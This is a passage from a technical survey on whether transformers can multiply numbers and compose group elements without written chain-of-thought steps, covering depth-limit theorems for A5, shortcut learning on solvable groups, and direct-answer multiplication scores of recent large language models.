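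Better labels have helped networks less in multiplying numbers longer than those in training. For addition, McLeish and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99 percent accuracy on 100-digit problems. Work on multiplication has mostly kept one factor short. *Position Coupling* (2024) describes a hand-built transformer that multiplies a number by a two-digit factor, although the idea can be extended to longer factors. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) limits its experiments to three-digit multipliers because multiplication is much harder than addition.

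A more radical change is to make each number a single token. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) build the token's vector from the bits that computers use to store a number's sign, size and significant digits. They report that even small language models can then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The answer is also one token, so the network has to produce the whole product in one forward pass and cannot use earlier digits of the answer to work out later ones.

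An earlier single-token method represented numbers with waves of different frequencies. This makes addition easy, because multiplying the matching components of two numbers gives the representation of their sum. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut, because each component of the product depends on many components of both factors. The calculation is equivalent to computing the column sums and carrying.

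### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, abandons the line of digits altogether. The method writes two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of the two bits that meet there. A small network then updates every cell by looking only at the cell itself and its eight neighbours. It learns a rule with two parts:

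- Values outside the first column move diagonally towards it, so that each partial product arrives in the row for its column of the answer.
- In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell.

For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the first column changes as follows, with the ones place on the left:

| Step | First column |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
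| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 2 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 2 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 2 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

After two steps, all the partial products have arrived and the column sums are complete. The carry from the 2 then moves along one place at a time. The final row stands for 1 + 2 + 32, which is 35.

The network has only 321 parameters and trained in 15 seconds on numbers of two to six bits. Wei generated grids from random stages of the calculation and trained the network to produce the correct next grid. After each update, the system rounds every cell to a whole number, which prevents small errors from building up. It multiplied every test pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits, about 683 times the longest in training. Factors of that size have about 1,233 decimal digits, and their products have up to 2,467. Each test above 16 bits used 50 random pairs.

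This is far beyond the 15 digits that Shen and colleagues and McLeish and colleagues reached, but the two kinds of result are not comparable. On 4,096-bit numbers, the network applies its two-layer rule about 4,106 times, each time to the grid left by the previous application, which amounts to more than 8,000 layers in sequence. Information moves only one cell per step, so a fixed number of repetitions would fail once the grid was large enough. The network gets more serial steps as the numbers get longer, much as a model does when it writes out its working, so its success does not show what a fixed-depth forward pass can do.

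The grid also makes the task easier for the network because it contains every partial product before the first step, whereas the two-layer transformer has to find and combine the right digits itself. Wei tested only binary numbers and notes that decimal carries would involve many more possible values. Doubling the length of the numbers multiplies the computation by about eight.

### Is long-range dependency part of multiplication?

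Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies. A middle digit of the product depends on factor digits many positions away, and training does not teach the network to connect them. Wei calls this dependency a "mirage", created by writing the numbers in a line and processing them all at once. Each step of long multiplication, as taught in school, involves only a few neighbouring digits. Wei also argues that it would be odd for transformers to fail because of distance, since attention was designed to connect distant positions.

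They are partly talking about different things. The distance between two digits depends on the layout, but whether the numbers are in a line or on a grid, the digit in column k depends on every partial product with i + j ≤ k. On the grid, that information still has to cross many cells, but Wei does not count this as long-range dependency because it moves one cell at a time.

By that definition, any calculation can avoid long-range dependency if it has enough steps. Wei accepts this and therefore calls a dependency a mirage only if the new arrangement also has a simpler rule and works better on unfamiliar problems. The grid meets both requirements, but partly by using more steps in sequence.

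Ordinary training seems to fail mainly because a middle digit depends on many partial products together, and the ordinary loss falls only slightly when the network includes just some of them. Distance between digits also does not explain the failure well. Bai and colleagues' successful network had its digits in the same line and at the same distances as the one that failed, and it learned to multiply once training rewarded progress towards the running column sum. The networks of Shen and colleagues also read numbers in a line.

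The grid network did not have that difficulty because its training supplied the correct result of every step. Wei also trained other designs on the grid, including transformers with 6,625 parameters. They learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply the rule repeatedly, so the grid layout alone was not enough. Wei did not train the 321-parameter network on final products alone. Doing so would have shown whether the grid makes multiplication easier to learn when training does not supply the intermediate results.

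## Long products whose one-pass limit is known

Integer multiplication is an imperfect test of when a model needs written steps, because fixed-depth circuits can multiply numbers of any length. A model that fails without steps may therefore be too small or badly trained. Researchers also study long products in a finite group, where they can work out how accurate any fixed-depth model could be. For one group with 60 elements, such a model can do no better than guessing, provided that a standard assumption about circuits holds.

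### The word problem

A group's word problem is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a light switch as a simple case. Each element either flips the switch or leaves it alone, and the product shows whether the switch has changed position. A harder case is to work out where one of five numbered balls ends up after a list of swaps.

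Two groups with 60 elements show what makes some word problems harder than others. The first, Z60, consists of the numbers 0 to 59 with addition modulo 60, like minutes on a clock. Adding 45, 30 and 20 gives 35 in any order, so it is enough to know how often each number occurs. The second, A5, consists of the even reorderings of five objects, which are those that an even number of two-object swaps can produce. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) builds all of them from two moves. "Swap" exchanges the first two objects and also the next two, while "cycle" moves every object one place to the right and the last object to the front. Starting from 0 1 2 3 4, the order of the moves changes the result:

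- Swap, then cycle: 1 0 3 2 4, then 4 1 0 3 2
- Cycle, then swap: 4 0 1 2 3, then 0 4 2 1 3

So counting the moves is not enough in A5. Both groups are equally easy for a model that writes down its running products, because each step combines two elements and there are only 3,600 ordered pairs to learn. A random guess is right one time in 60 (0.0167) in either group.

### Experiments from 2024

The paper in which Li and colleagues proved what written steps add to a transformer also tested small models on four tasks. These were addition modulo 2 or 7, sequences of reorderings of five objects, repeated squaring, and working out the output of a logic circuit. Training ran for up to a million steps, each on 64 new random problems, under one of three conditions:

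- Answer only: the model learns to predict the final answer.
- Chain: the model learns to write the intermediate results, which it can then read back.
- Hints: the model learns to predict the intermediate results at the positions of the input, but it cannot read them back.

Written steps give a model extra information in training and a scratchpad to work in, and the hints separate these two effects by providing only the information. With hints, models with few layers could add modulo 7 at moderate lengths, although a chain worked much better for long sequences. On reorderings, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, while models with a chain solved the task. A chain also greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and logic circuits, especially for models with few layers. Models trained on answers alone did worse than those trained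 with hints.

Li and colleagues saw these results as support for their theory that a chain makes serial computation possible. But repeated squaring is weak support, because the results soon repeat with moduli as small as theirs. For example, repeatedly squaring 2 modulo 11 gives 4, 5, 3, 9, then 4 again. A fixed-depth circuit could count the squarings and look up the answer in a table, so the models without a chain failed at a task that has a shallow solution.

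Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal added a group between the easy and hard cases, A4×Z5. Each element pairs one of the 12 even reorderings of four objects with a number modulo 5, which again makes 60 elements. Order matters in this group, but it is solvable, so fixed-depth circuits can compute its products. For each group, the researchers looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy on whole sequences. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each element, needed only one layer for all three groups at every length. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences in A5, as the theory predicts, but also in A4×Z5. Merrill and colleagues suggested that transformers may be unable to represent the shallow solution, or that training may have trouble finding it.

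### The ceiling and three degrees of seriality

These experiments showed that models without a chain of thought fail on long sequences, but not how well such a model could possibly do. To supply that figure, He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the highest probability of a correct answer that any circuit with depth at most d and at most n^s gates can reach on inputs of length n. The circuit may use random bits, and the probability is averaged over random inputs. The constants d and s must stay fixed as n grows, because otherwise lookup tables would make every ceiling 1.

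They then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if every family of fixed-depth circuits gets some inputs wrong.
- It is average-case serial if, on long enough inputs, every such circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of them.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling is the chance level, apart from a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

Inherent seriality alone does not limit average accuracy much. Suppose nearly all the A5 sequences in a test contain at most three moves other than the identity. A shallow circuit can find those moves and multiply them, so its accuracy is close to 1, even though it fails on some of the rare sequences with more of them.

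The group S5, which contains all 120 reorderings of five objects, is average-case serial. A circuit can count the odd reorderings in a sequence to tell whether the product is odd or even. Guessing among the 60 remaining candidates is then right one time in 60, twice the chance level. No fixed-depth circuit does noticeably better on long sequences. A5 has no such shortcut, so it is maximally serial. Both results depend on an unproved assumption.

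### Why a small advantage on A5 would be enough

The assumption is a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1. It holds that, at every sufficiently large length, any given family of fixed-depth circuits gets at least one A5 sequence wrong. One error per length is a long way from chance accuracy, so He and colleagues need an argument that connects the two. They build on work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola from 2013:

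1. Suppose that a fixed-depth circuit computes the product of random A5 sequences slightly more often than one time in 60.
2. Take any sequence g_1, …, g_n and disguise it with random elements h_0, …, h_n by replacing each g_i with h_(i−1)⁻¹ g_i h_i. When these are multiplied, the inner random elements cancel, which leaves h_0⁻¹ (g_1 g_2 … g_n) h_n.
3. The disguised sequence is completely random, so the circuit has its usual small advantage on it. Removing h_0 and h_n from its answer gives a guess at the original product.
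4. Make many such guesses in parallel. The pattern of errors is the same for every original sequence, so a circuit can store it in advance and pick the one product that fits the guesses.

The result would be a fixed-depth circuit that is right on every sequence, which contradicts the assumption. Step 4 would fail for S5 because a circuit that determines only whether the product is odd or even can already be right more than one time in 120, yet its guesses may fit all 60 products of that parity equally well.

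If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the ceiling for A5 would be 1. The three theorems that follow would still be true but would no longer limit what a model can do on A5.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

All three theorems use the fact that a fixed number of forward passes amounts to a fixed-depth circuit. They hold for every transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision, however it was trained.

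Under the Necessity theorem, a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if an experimenter replaces the chain it wrote with text that doesn't depend on that chain, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The proof is that the original chain no longer affects the answer, so one could skip it, produce the replacement text directly and run one forward pass with exactly the same results. That shorter procedure is a fixed-depth circuit, however many passes the model used to write the original chain.

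The Depth theorem asks whether a shallow computation could write a chain like the model's own. For each question, it compares the probabilities of the possible chains from the two sources. Their distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no chain can come from both. With η for the average distance, the theorem states:

accuracy with the chain − ceiling ≤ η

He and colleagues prove this by swapping the model's chain for the imitation. The swap changes accuracy by at most η, and by the Necessity theorem, accuracy after the swap is at most the ceiling. If a model computes long A5 products perfectly, any shallow imitation of its chains must therefore be at a distance of about 59/60, so the imitation almost never produces the right kind of chain. Each part of a successful chain must build on earlier parts over a number of rounds that grows with the input, though the theorem does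 not determine how fast. He and colleagues conjecture that the chain needs at least about n/log n tokens.

According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. This is because the model answers in one forward pass, which is itself a shallow circuit, so the serial work is done by the time the chain ends.

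If a model still answers correctly after someone alters its chain, the altered chain and the question together must therefore contain the answer in an easily readable form. But a fall in accuracy does not prove that the answer is no longer easy to read. He and colleagues built two rules for answering from the same chains, in which many copies of the answer follow the running products. One rule picks the most common element, and the other first checks that the steps are in order. After the tokens were randomly shuffled, the first rule was still right every time, while the second fell to chance.

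### Small transformers with and without a chain

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch on four groups, with one token per group element. Some models learned to write the running products before answering. Others answered directly, but were trained to predict the correct running product at every input position, as with Li and colleagues' hints.

On A5, the models with a chain reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128 elements. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the chance level of 0.0167. Accuracy still depended on the chain in models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. In one experiment with 32 elements, these models scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with their chains and between 0.014 and 0.019 without them.

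The drop matches the theorem, but it isn't evidence that A5 needs a chain, because models with a chain also fell to chance on Z60 and A4×Z5, where the ceiling is 1. These models had learned to rely on the running products and had no other method. The theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy after erasure, so a model can score below it.

The models trained without a chain are more informative. These are the results for four-layer models on sequences of 128 elements:

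| Group | Chance | Ceiling for long sequences | Accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | About 1 |
| A4×Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | About 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60, if the assumption holds | About 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60, if the assumption holds | About 1/60 |

On shorter A5 sequences, models could do well without a chain of thought. He and colleagues measured how far into a sequence the predicted running products stayed at least 90 percent accurate. Two-layer models reached about 8 elements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

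A forward pass can therefore combine far more elements than the model has layers. If each layer combined neighbouring results in pairs, models with two, four and eight layers could combine 4, 16 and 256 elements. The two smaller models exceeded these lengths, but the eight-layer model reached only 110, so its limit probably reflects its training as well as its depth. The theorems predict that accuracy will eventually collapse at any fixed depth, but they don't give the length at which this happens.

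He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every k-th running product, which gives a chain of n/k steps. Only the full chain of n steps reached an accuracy of 1.000, and every shorter chain left accuracy at chance. They conclude that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain that writes every second product also grows with the input, and each of its steps combines just three elements, which a model that can track 30 can easily do. This chain must therefore have failed because of the training, in which the models had to skip an intermediate result from the start without first learning to write it.

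Models trained on final answers alone stayed at chance accuracy on all four groups, even for sums of eight numbers modulo 60. On S5, after 120,000 training steps, they still could not tell whether the product was odd or even. Training with the running targets made a large difference, although the models could never read those targets back.

He and colleagues also tested parity, the light-switch problem. If a model's numbers have a constant number of bits, the ceiling on its parity accuracy for long sequences is one half, and this result needs no unproved assumption. Yet 15 of 18 models with running targets and no chain were at least 99.7 percent accurate on sequences of up to 256 elements, which were evidently too short for this limit to matter.

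### A shallow solution that training misses

The result for A4×Z5 is the closest parallel to multiplication. Adding the numbers modulo 5 is easy, so the difficulty lies in the reorderings of four objects. Each even reordering of four objects is a "double swap", which exchanges two separate pairs, or no swap at all, combined with zero, one or two turns of a fixed three-object cycle. A fixed-depth circuit can compute a long product like this:

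1. At every position, count the turns so far, modulo 3.
2. Use that count to translate each double swap. A turn changes the three possible double swaps into one another in a fixed cycle.
3. Count how often each translated double swap occurs, modulo 2. These swaps can be combined in any order.
4. Put the combined double swap together with the total number of turns.

Order matters only in the second step, which requires just the result of the first count. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that constructions of this general kind exist for all solvable cases. Their depth depends on the number of possible states and not on the length of the sequence, but their width grows with that length. This rules out the first of Merrill and colleagues' two explanations, provided the network is deep and wide enough. The general theorem allows far more than four layers, but this group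 needs only two rounds of counting, which suggests that four could be enough.

The models trained by He and colleagues learned the first count but not the second. The total number of turns and the sum modulo 5 together divide the 60 elements into 15 classes of four. The models identified the right class at least 99.9 percent of the time but the right element only 24.9 to 25.1 percent of the time, so they were guessing among the four elements in the class.

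Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, independently found the same pattern. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the running product at every position in sequences of 100 elements. On A4, the even reorderings of four objects, a model predicted the right class 99.96 percent of the time and the right element 24.98 percent of the time. Element accuracy fell to about one in eight for groups with classes of eight and one in twelve for groups with classes of twelve.

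Reordering the earlier elements in a sequence barely changed the predictions, so the models seemed to be counting elements and ignoring their order. Zhang and Li prove that this strategy produces exactly these scores. For a finite group with random inputs, the best accuracy of any method that ignores order approaches 1 divided by the class size. For classes of four, their bound is within 0.7 percentage points of 25 percent after 17 elements.

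More training did not fix the problem. After five million updates on S4, the group of all 24 reorderings of four objects, a model could track only the first nine elements. Beyond that, it still almost always identified the correct class but guessed which of the class's twelve members was the answer.

A possible reason is that the examples push the weights in conflicting directions. Each one pushes the model towards a particular member of the class, but these pushes largely cancel out if the model cannot yet tell the members apart. At the 40th position, Zhang and Li found that the combined push was only 0.8 to 3.3 percent as large as the separate pushes added together. This resembles the middle digits of a product, where including one more partial product brings little reward. But the models still could not track longer sequences when the training signal was altered directly, so Zhang and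 Li do not claim that cancellation causes the failure.

Training sometimes produces models that do more than simple counting. Using a different transformer design and different inputs, Zhang and Li found a model that divided S4 into six classes of four, a division in which the order of multiplication matters. The model identified the class almost perfectly for 20 elements, but its accuracy fell to 72 percent by the 100th. Such intermediate solutions appeared in five of 21 runs. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open when training leads transformers to these shortcuts.

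The models on A4×Z5 learned from a correct running product at every position, so they also had more help than the models that failed at multiplication after ordinary training. But the translated double swaps, which the second count depends on, were never separate targets. Bai and colleagues made multiplication learnable by adding a missing intermediate result, the running column sum, as a target. Adding the translated double swaps as targets might work here too.

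### Limits on absorbing the steps

Implicit chain-of-thought training teaches a model to answer directly, without written steps. He and colleagues point out that the theorems therefore limit such a model just as they limit one that never saw a chain. If the assumption holds, no such training can raise accuracy noticeably above chance on sufficiently long A5 sequences. Feeding vectors back into the model instead of tokens does not remove the limit either, unless the number of repetitions grows with the input.

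This is consistent with the success of stepwise internalization on multiplication, where the ceiling is 1. The model also gets extra forward passes as it writes the digits of a long product, whereas an A5 product is always a single token.

Gradually removing the written steps could help on tasks like A4×Z5, where a shallow solution exists but training with running targets did not find it. Tsilivis and colleagues' success with reorderings of three objects also suggests this. Even for A5, a model might learn to do the steps internally for sequences of moderate length, since eight layers could track about 110 elements without a written chain.

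## Large models asked for a product directly

Unlike the small transformers in the earlier experiments, whose training data the researchers chose, large general-purpose models learn from data that outsiders mostly can't inspect. Many also write out their working unless something stops them, so testing how well they multiply without written steps first requires making them answer immediately.

### Ways to force a direct answer

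Testers usually combine several of these methods:

- Instructions: Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, told models to reply immediately with just the number. Their prompts also included ten solved problems that showed only the answers.
- A pre-filled answer: the tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Answer:", so that the model continues with the number.
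- An output cap: Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small open models prompts of the form "47 × 36 =" and let them produce at most ten tokens. The longest products in their test have seven digits, which leaves no room for partial products.
- Reasoning switched off: many recent models write a long chain of thought before their reply, and some developers offer a setting that disables it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) combines this setting with an instruction to give only the final answer.

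Some of these methods are unavailable on some models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not accept pre-filled replies. According to the developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has no setting for zero reasoning, so testers can only turn its reasoning down to "low".

### What can distort the score

Models sometimes write steps even when asked to answer without them. When Baherwani and colleagues asked for a row of counting numbers before the answer, Opus 4.5 worked through the problem in about 60 percent of its replies and Opus 4.6 in about 90 percent. The researchers discarded these replies, but models write steps more often on hard problems, so the remaining problems are easier than average. On nested arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 67 percent on the remaining replies, compared with 57 and 58 percent in two set-ups that almost eliminated written reasoning.

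With a closed model, the tester sees only what the company's interface returns and has to trust that the setting turns reasoning off. Even if it does, a model that loops its layers may do extra serial computation before answering directly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Astra partly uses this kind of looping. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks more loops could let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but notes that making the model larger would have the same effect.

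Bolton and colleagues point out that commercial models often use tools for large calculations, so a correct product may also have come from a calculator. A tester who runs an open model on their own hardware can rule out both tools and hidden text.

A correct answer may also come from memory. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model may have seen many of their products in training. Random four-digit problems largely avoid this, because there are far more four-digit pairs.

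Finally, a model may fail because the format is unfamiliar. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got none of the four-digit products right without examples in the prompt and 90.6 percent right with ten. It scored 99.3 percent on the same problems through a commercial service, so the way a provider runs a model can also affect its accuracy.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 got 29.2 percent of two-digit products right after seeing a few examples. Deng and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on longer numbers, with five examples in each prompt:

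| Digits | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, with steps | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2% | 43% | 4% | 77% |
| 5×5 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 7×7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 9×9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Written steps helped GPT-4 a lot on four- and five-digit multiplication but hardly at all on longer numbers. A fine-tuned GPT-2 Small got every seven-digit and nine-digit product right with steps, so the method works at those lengths. GPT-4 had room to write the steps but could not carry out that many without a mistake.

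### Four-digit products in 2025 and 2026

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 newer models 1,000 random four-digit problems, with ten examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off:

| Model | Direct accuracy, 4×4 digits | Accepts a pre-filled answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | Yes |
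| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | Yes |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | No |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5% | Yes |

Every model did far better than GPT-4, which had scored 4 percent. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by score, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. The order doesn't follow general ability, since Llama 4 Maverick is ahead of all three Claude models.

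The jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because both models are closed and neither accepts a pre-filled answer. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3.5-397B, which still reached 90.6 percent when the researchers ran it themselves.

Baherwani and colleagues state that most models solve more than 90 percent of three-digit problems directly and that frontier models cannot solve five-digit problems without a chain of thought, but they give no exact scores for either length. Failure at five digits would be a steep drop for models that get 98 or 99 percent of four-digit products right. Small models struggle with much shorter numbers. In the tests by Bolton and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 E2B scored 40 percent on two-digit numbers and 2.6 percent on three-digit numbers, while Qwen3.5-2B scored 26.5 percent on three-digit numbers.

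There appear to be no matching scores for these 13 models with reasoning switched on. The closest result is from *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026), which does not describe stopping models from writing steps. In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on problems up to about the difficulty of multiplying two five-digit numbers, and its accuracy began to fall only at around ten digits. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

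There appear to be no published direct-answer multiplication scores for the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing that Astra seems to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", but gives no figures for multiplication.

### The first digit and the last

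*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that models were much better at the first digit of a product than the last. The last digit should be the easiest, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. When asked for 592 × 392, which is 232,064, two Llama 2 models both gave the first digit, 2, with high confidence. Only about 20 percent of their samples had the correct last digit, 4, which requires only multiplying 2 × 2.

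The researchers then supplied all the correct digits except the last. To measure each model's confidence, they ran it many times with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows the average confidence in the correct digit across ten five-digit multiplications:

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the correct higher digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
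| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the first digit by rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400, which gives 240,000. They also argue that a model probably cannot always find the first digit without written steps, although fixed-depth circuits can.

The effect of the supplied digits is more surprising, since the last digit does not depend on them. Gambardella and colleagues propose that a model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect text, and that a wrong digit makes further wrong digits more likely. The models may also lose track of place value. For 592 × 392, the Llama models' most common output in the last position was an end-of-answer marker, so they often stopped one digit short. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only three older models with similar architectures.

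Newer small models also estimate a product's size better than they compute its exact digits. Bolton and colleagues report that when Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, its answer was off by 1.1 percent on average. An error of that size in 41,779,965 is about 460,000, which leaves the first digit intact but can change almost all the others.

The wrong digits also followed patterns. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in being even or odd 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. In the two highest columns, most mistakes were off by exactly 1, which suggests faulty carries.

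Bolton and colleagues think the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit the small multiplication network of Bai and colleagues, which represented even and odd digits on separate pentagons. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it is not a general feature of direct multiplication. Bolton and colleagues also examined only the models' answers, not their internal states.

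### Arithmetic load in text, images and audio

Balter and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as multiplication gets harder. They define the arithmetic load of a problem as

C = total number of digits × number of nonzero digits

and count the digits of both factors together. For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16, and for 8331 × 5015 it is 8 × 7 = 56. If both factors have k digits and no zeros, C is 4k², or four times the number of partial products. The measure is crude, as Balter and colleagues acknowledge: 4000 × 3000 also has a load of 16 but is much easier than 47 × 36.

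For each model, they fitted a curve to the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁C)))

A higher β₀ means better accuracy on easy problems, and a more negative β₁ means a faster decline. For GPT-5.4, β₀ is 11.08 and β₁ is −0.161, so accuracy falls to 50 percent at a load of about 69. The curves for problems written in numerals imply these accuracies for factors without zeros:

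| Model | Load at 50% accuracy | 3×3 digits (C = 36) | 4×4 digits (C = 64) | 5×5 digits (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | Under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

These scores are estimated from the fitted curves, not measured separately at each length. The models may have written steps, so the scores can't be treated as direct-answer results.

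The test included 10,000 problems, each presented as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. In separate checks, models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so most mistakes came from the calculation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the load at which accuracy was 50 percent stayed between 52 and 54 in every format, but for Grok 4.20 it fell from 70 for typed numerals to 51 for images of numbers written as words.

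Balter and colleagues also looked for signs of which method two Qwen models prefer. They measured how likely each model found an opening sentence that described one of three methods:

- Column multiplication: start with the ones digits and carry.
- Decomposition: split one factor, so that 47 × 36 becomes 40 × 36 + 7 × 36.
- Rounding and adjusting: turn 49 × 51 into 50² − 1.

Of the three methods, decomposition had the most likely opening on average in both models, with text and with images. But the preference was slight in the smaller model, and in the larger one a neutral opening was more likely than any of the three. The favoured method matched the one that suited the problem in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

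Further training on examples of a single method made the models worse. Across 432 comparisons for each model, it corrected one answer and made 113 correct answers wrong in the smaller model, and corrected four and made 117 wrong in the larger. Balter and colleagues conclude that the models already do better by choosing among methods than they would with any one method imposed. However, training on the general style of written solutions, without teaching a particular method, also did much more harm than good, so the training itself may have caused the damage. The evidence on openings concerns what a model is likely to write, not how it calculates when it answers directly.

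### Why a wrong answer does not reveal a depth limit

If a model had too few layers for long multiplication, its accuracy would fall as the numbers got longer. Occasional slips, which Balter and colleagues use to explain the decline, would have the same effect even in a model with enough layers, because longer problems offer more chances for error.

A model's accuracy can also change greatly while its number of layers stays the same. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 0 to 90.6 percent when given ten examples. Opus 4.5 rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent when the numbers from 1 to 100 were placed before the answer, although they were the same for every problem and contained no working. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers directly after Deng and colleagues changed its training, so GPT-4's failure on five digits was almost certainly not caused by too few layers.

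A correct direct answer is more informative, provided the tester has ruled out hidden steps, tools and memorised products. Qwen3.5-397B comes closest to meeting these conditions, and it evidently does not need written steps for most four-digit products.

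## Large models asked for the result of many operations at once

In nested arithmetic, some operations cannot start until others have finished. Compared with a single long product, it is therefore a more direct test of how many operations in a row a large model can carry out without writing them down.

### Expressions with five to seven operations

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, ran such a test with 3,000 randomly generated expressions. Each one combines six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99 using five to seven operations. The models saw ten solved examples and an instruction to reply at once with just the number. One of the expressions, in the notation of the programming language Python, is:

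`(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))`

The symbol `//` means division rounded down to a whole number. If operations that do not depend on each other run in parallel, the calculation takes five rounds:

| Round | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35 × 23, and in parallel 77 − (−56) | −805 and 133 |
| 2 | −805 ÷ 30, rounded down | −27 |
| 3 | −27 × −68 | 1,836 |
| 4 | −65 − 1,836 | −1,901 |
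| 5 | 133 − (−1,901) | 2,034 |

A network could save a round by regrouping. The last two subtractions amount to 133 + 65 + 1,836, and the network can add 133 and 65 while it is still working on the product. It must still do a multiplication, a division, another multiplication and an addition in that order, because each operation after the first uses the previous result. Each round also takes several steps inside the network; for example, −35 × 23 is itself a two-digit long multiplication. Small mistakes carry through to the end, so a model that rounded −26.8 to −26 would answer 1,966.

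Evaluating an expression with five to seven operations as written takes three to seven rounds. Large models have dozens of layers, so they may be able to do this without written steps. Feng and colleagues' theorem about nested expressions does not apply here, because it concerns expressions whose length grows without limit.

Even so, most models got most of the answers wrong. GPT-4 scored 10.5 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 25.0, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.8 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2. Newer models did not always do much better. GPT-5.1 scored 15.7 percent, barely above the much older GPT-4o's 15.0.

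Occasional errors are enough to explain these scores without a depth limit, as with long products. If a typical expression has six operations and errors in each are independent, Opus 4.5's score corresponds to about 88 percent accuracy per operation, and GPT-4's to about 69 percent.

### Repeating the question or adding filler

A model may fail on a nested expression because it has too few layers for the chain of operations or too few positions in which to do the work and store the results. Extra text that contains no working can help distinguish these causes. Greenblatt tried stating the problem ten times in the prompt and, in a separate version, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 after the problem as filler tokens.

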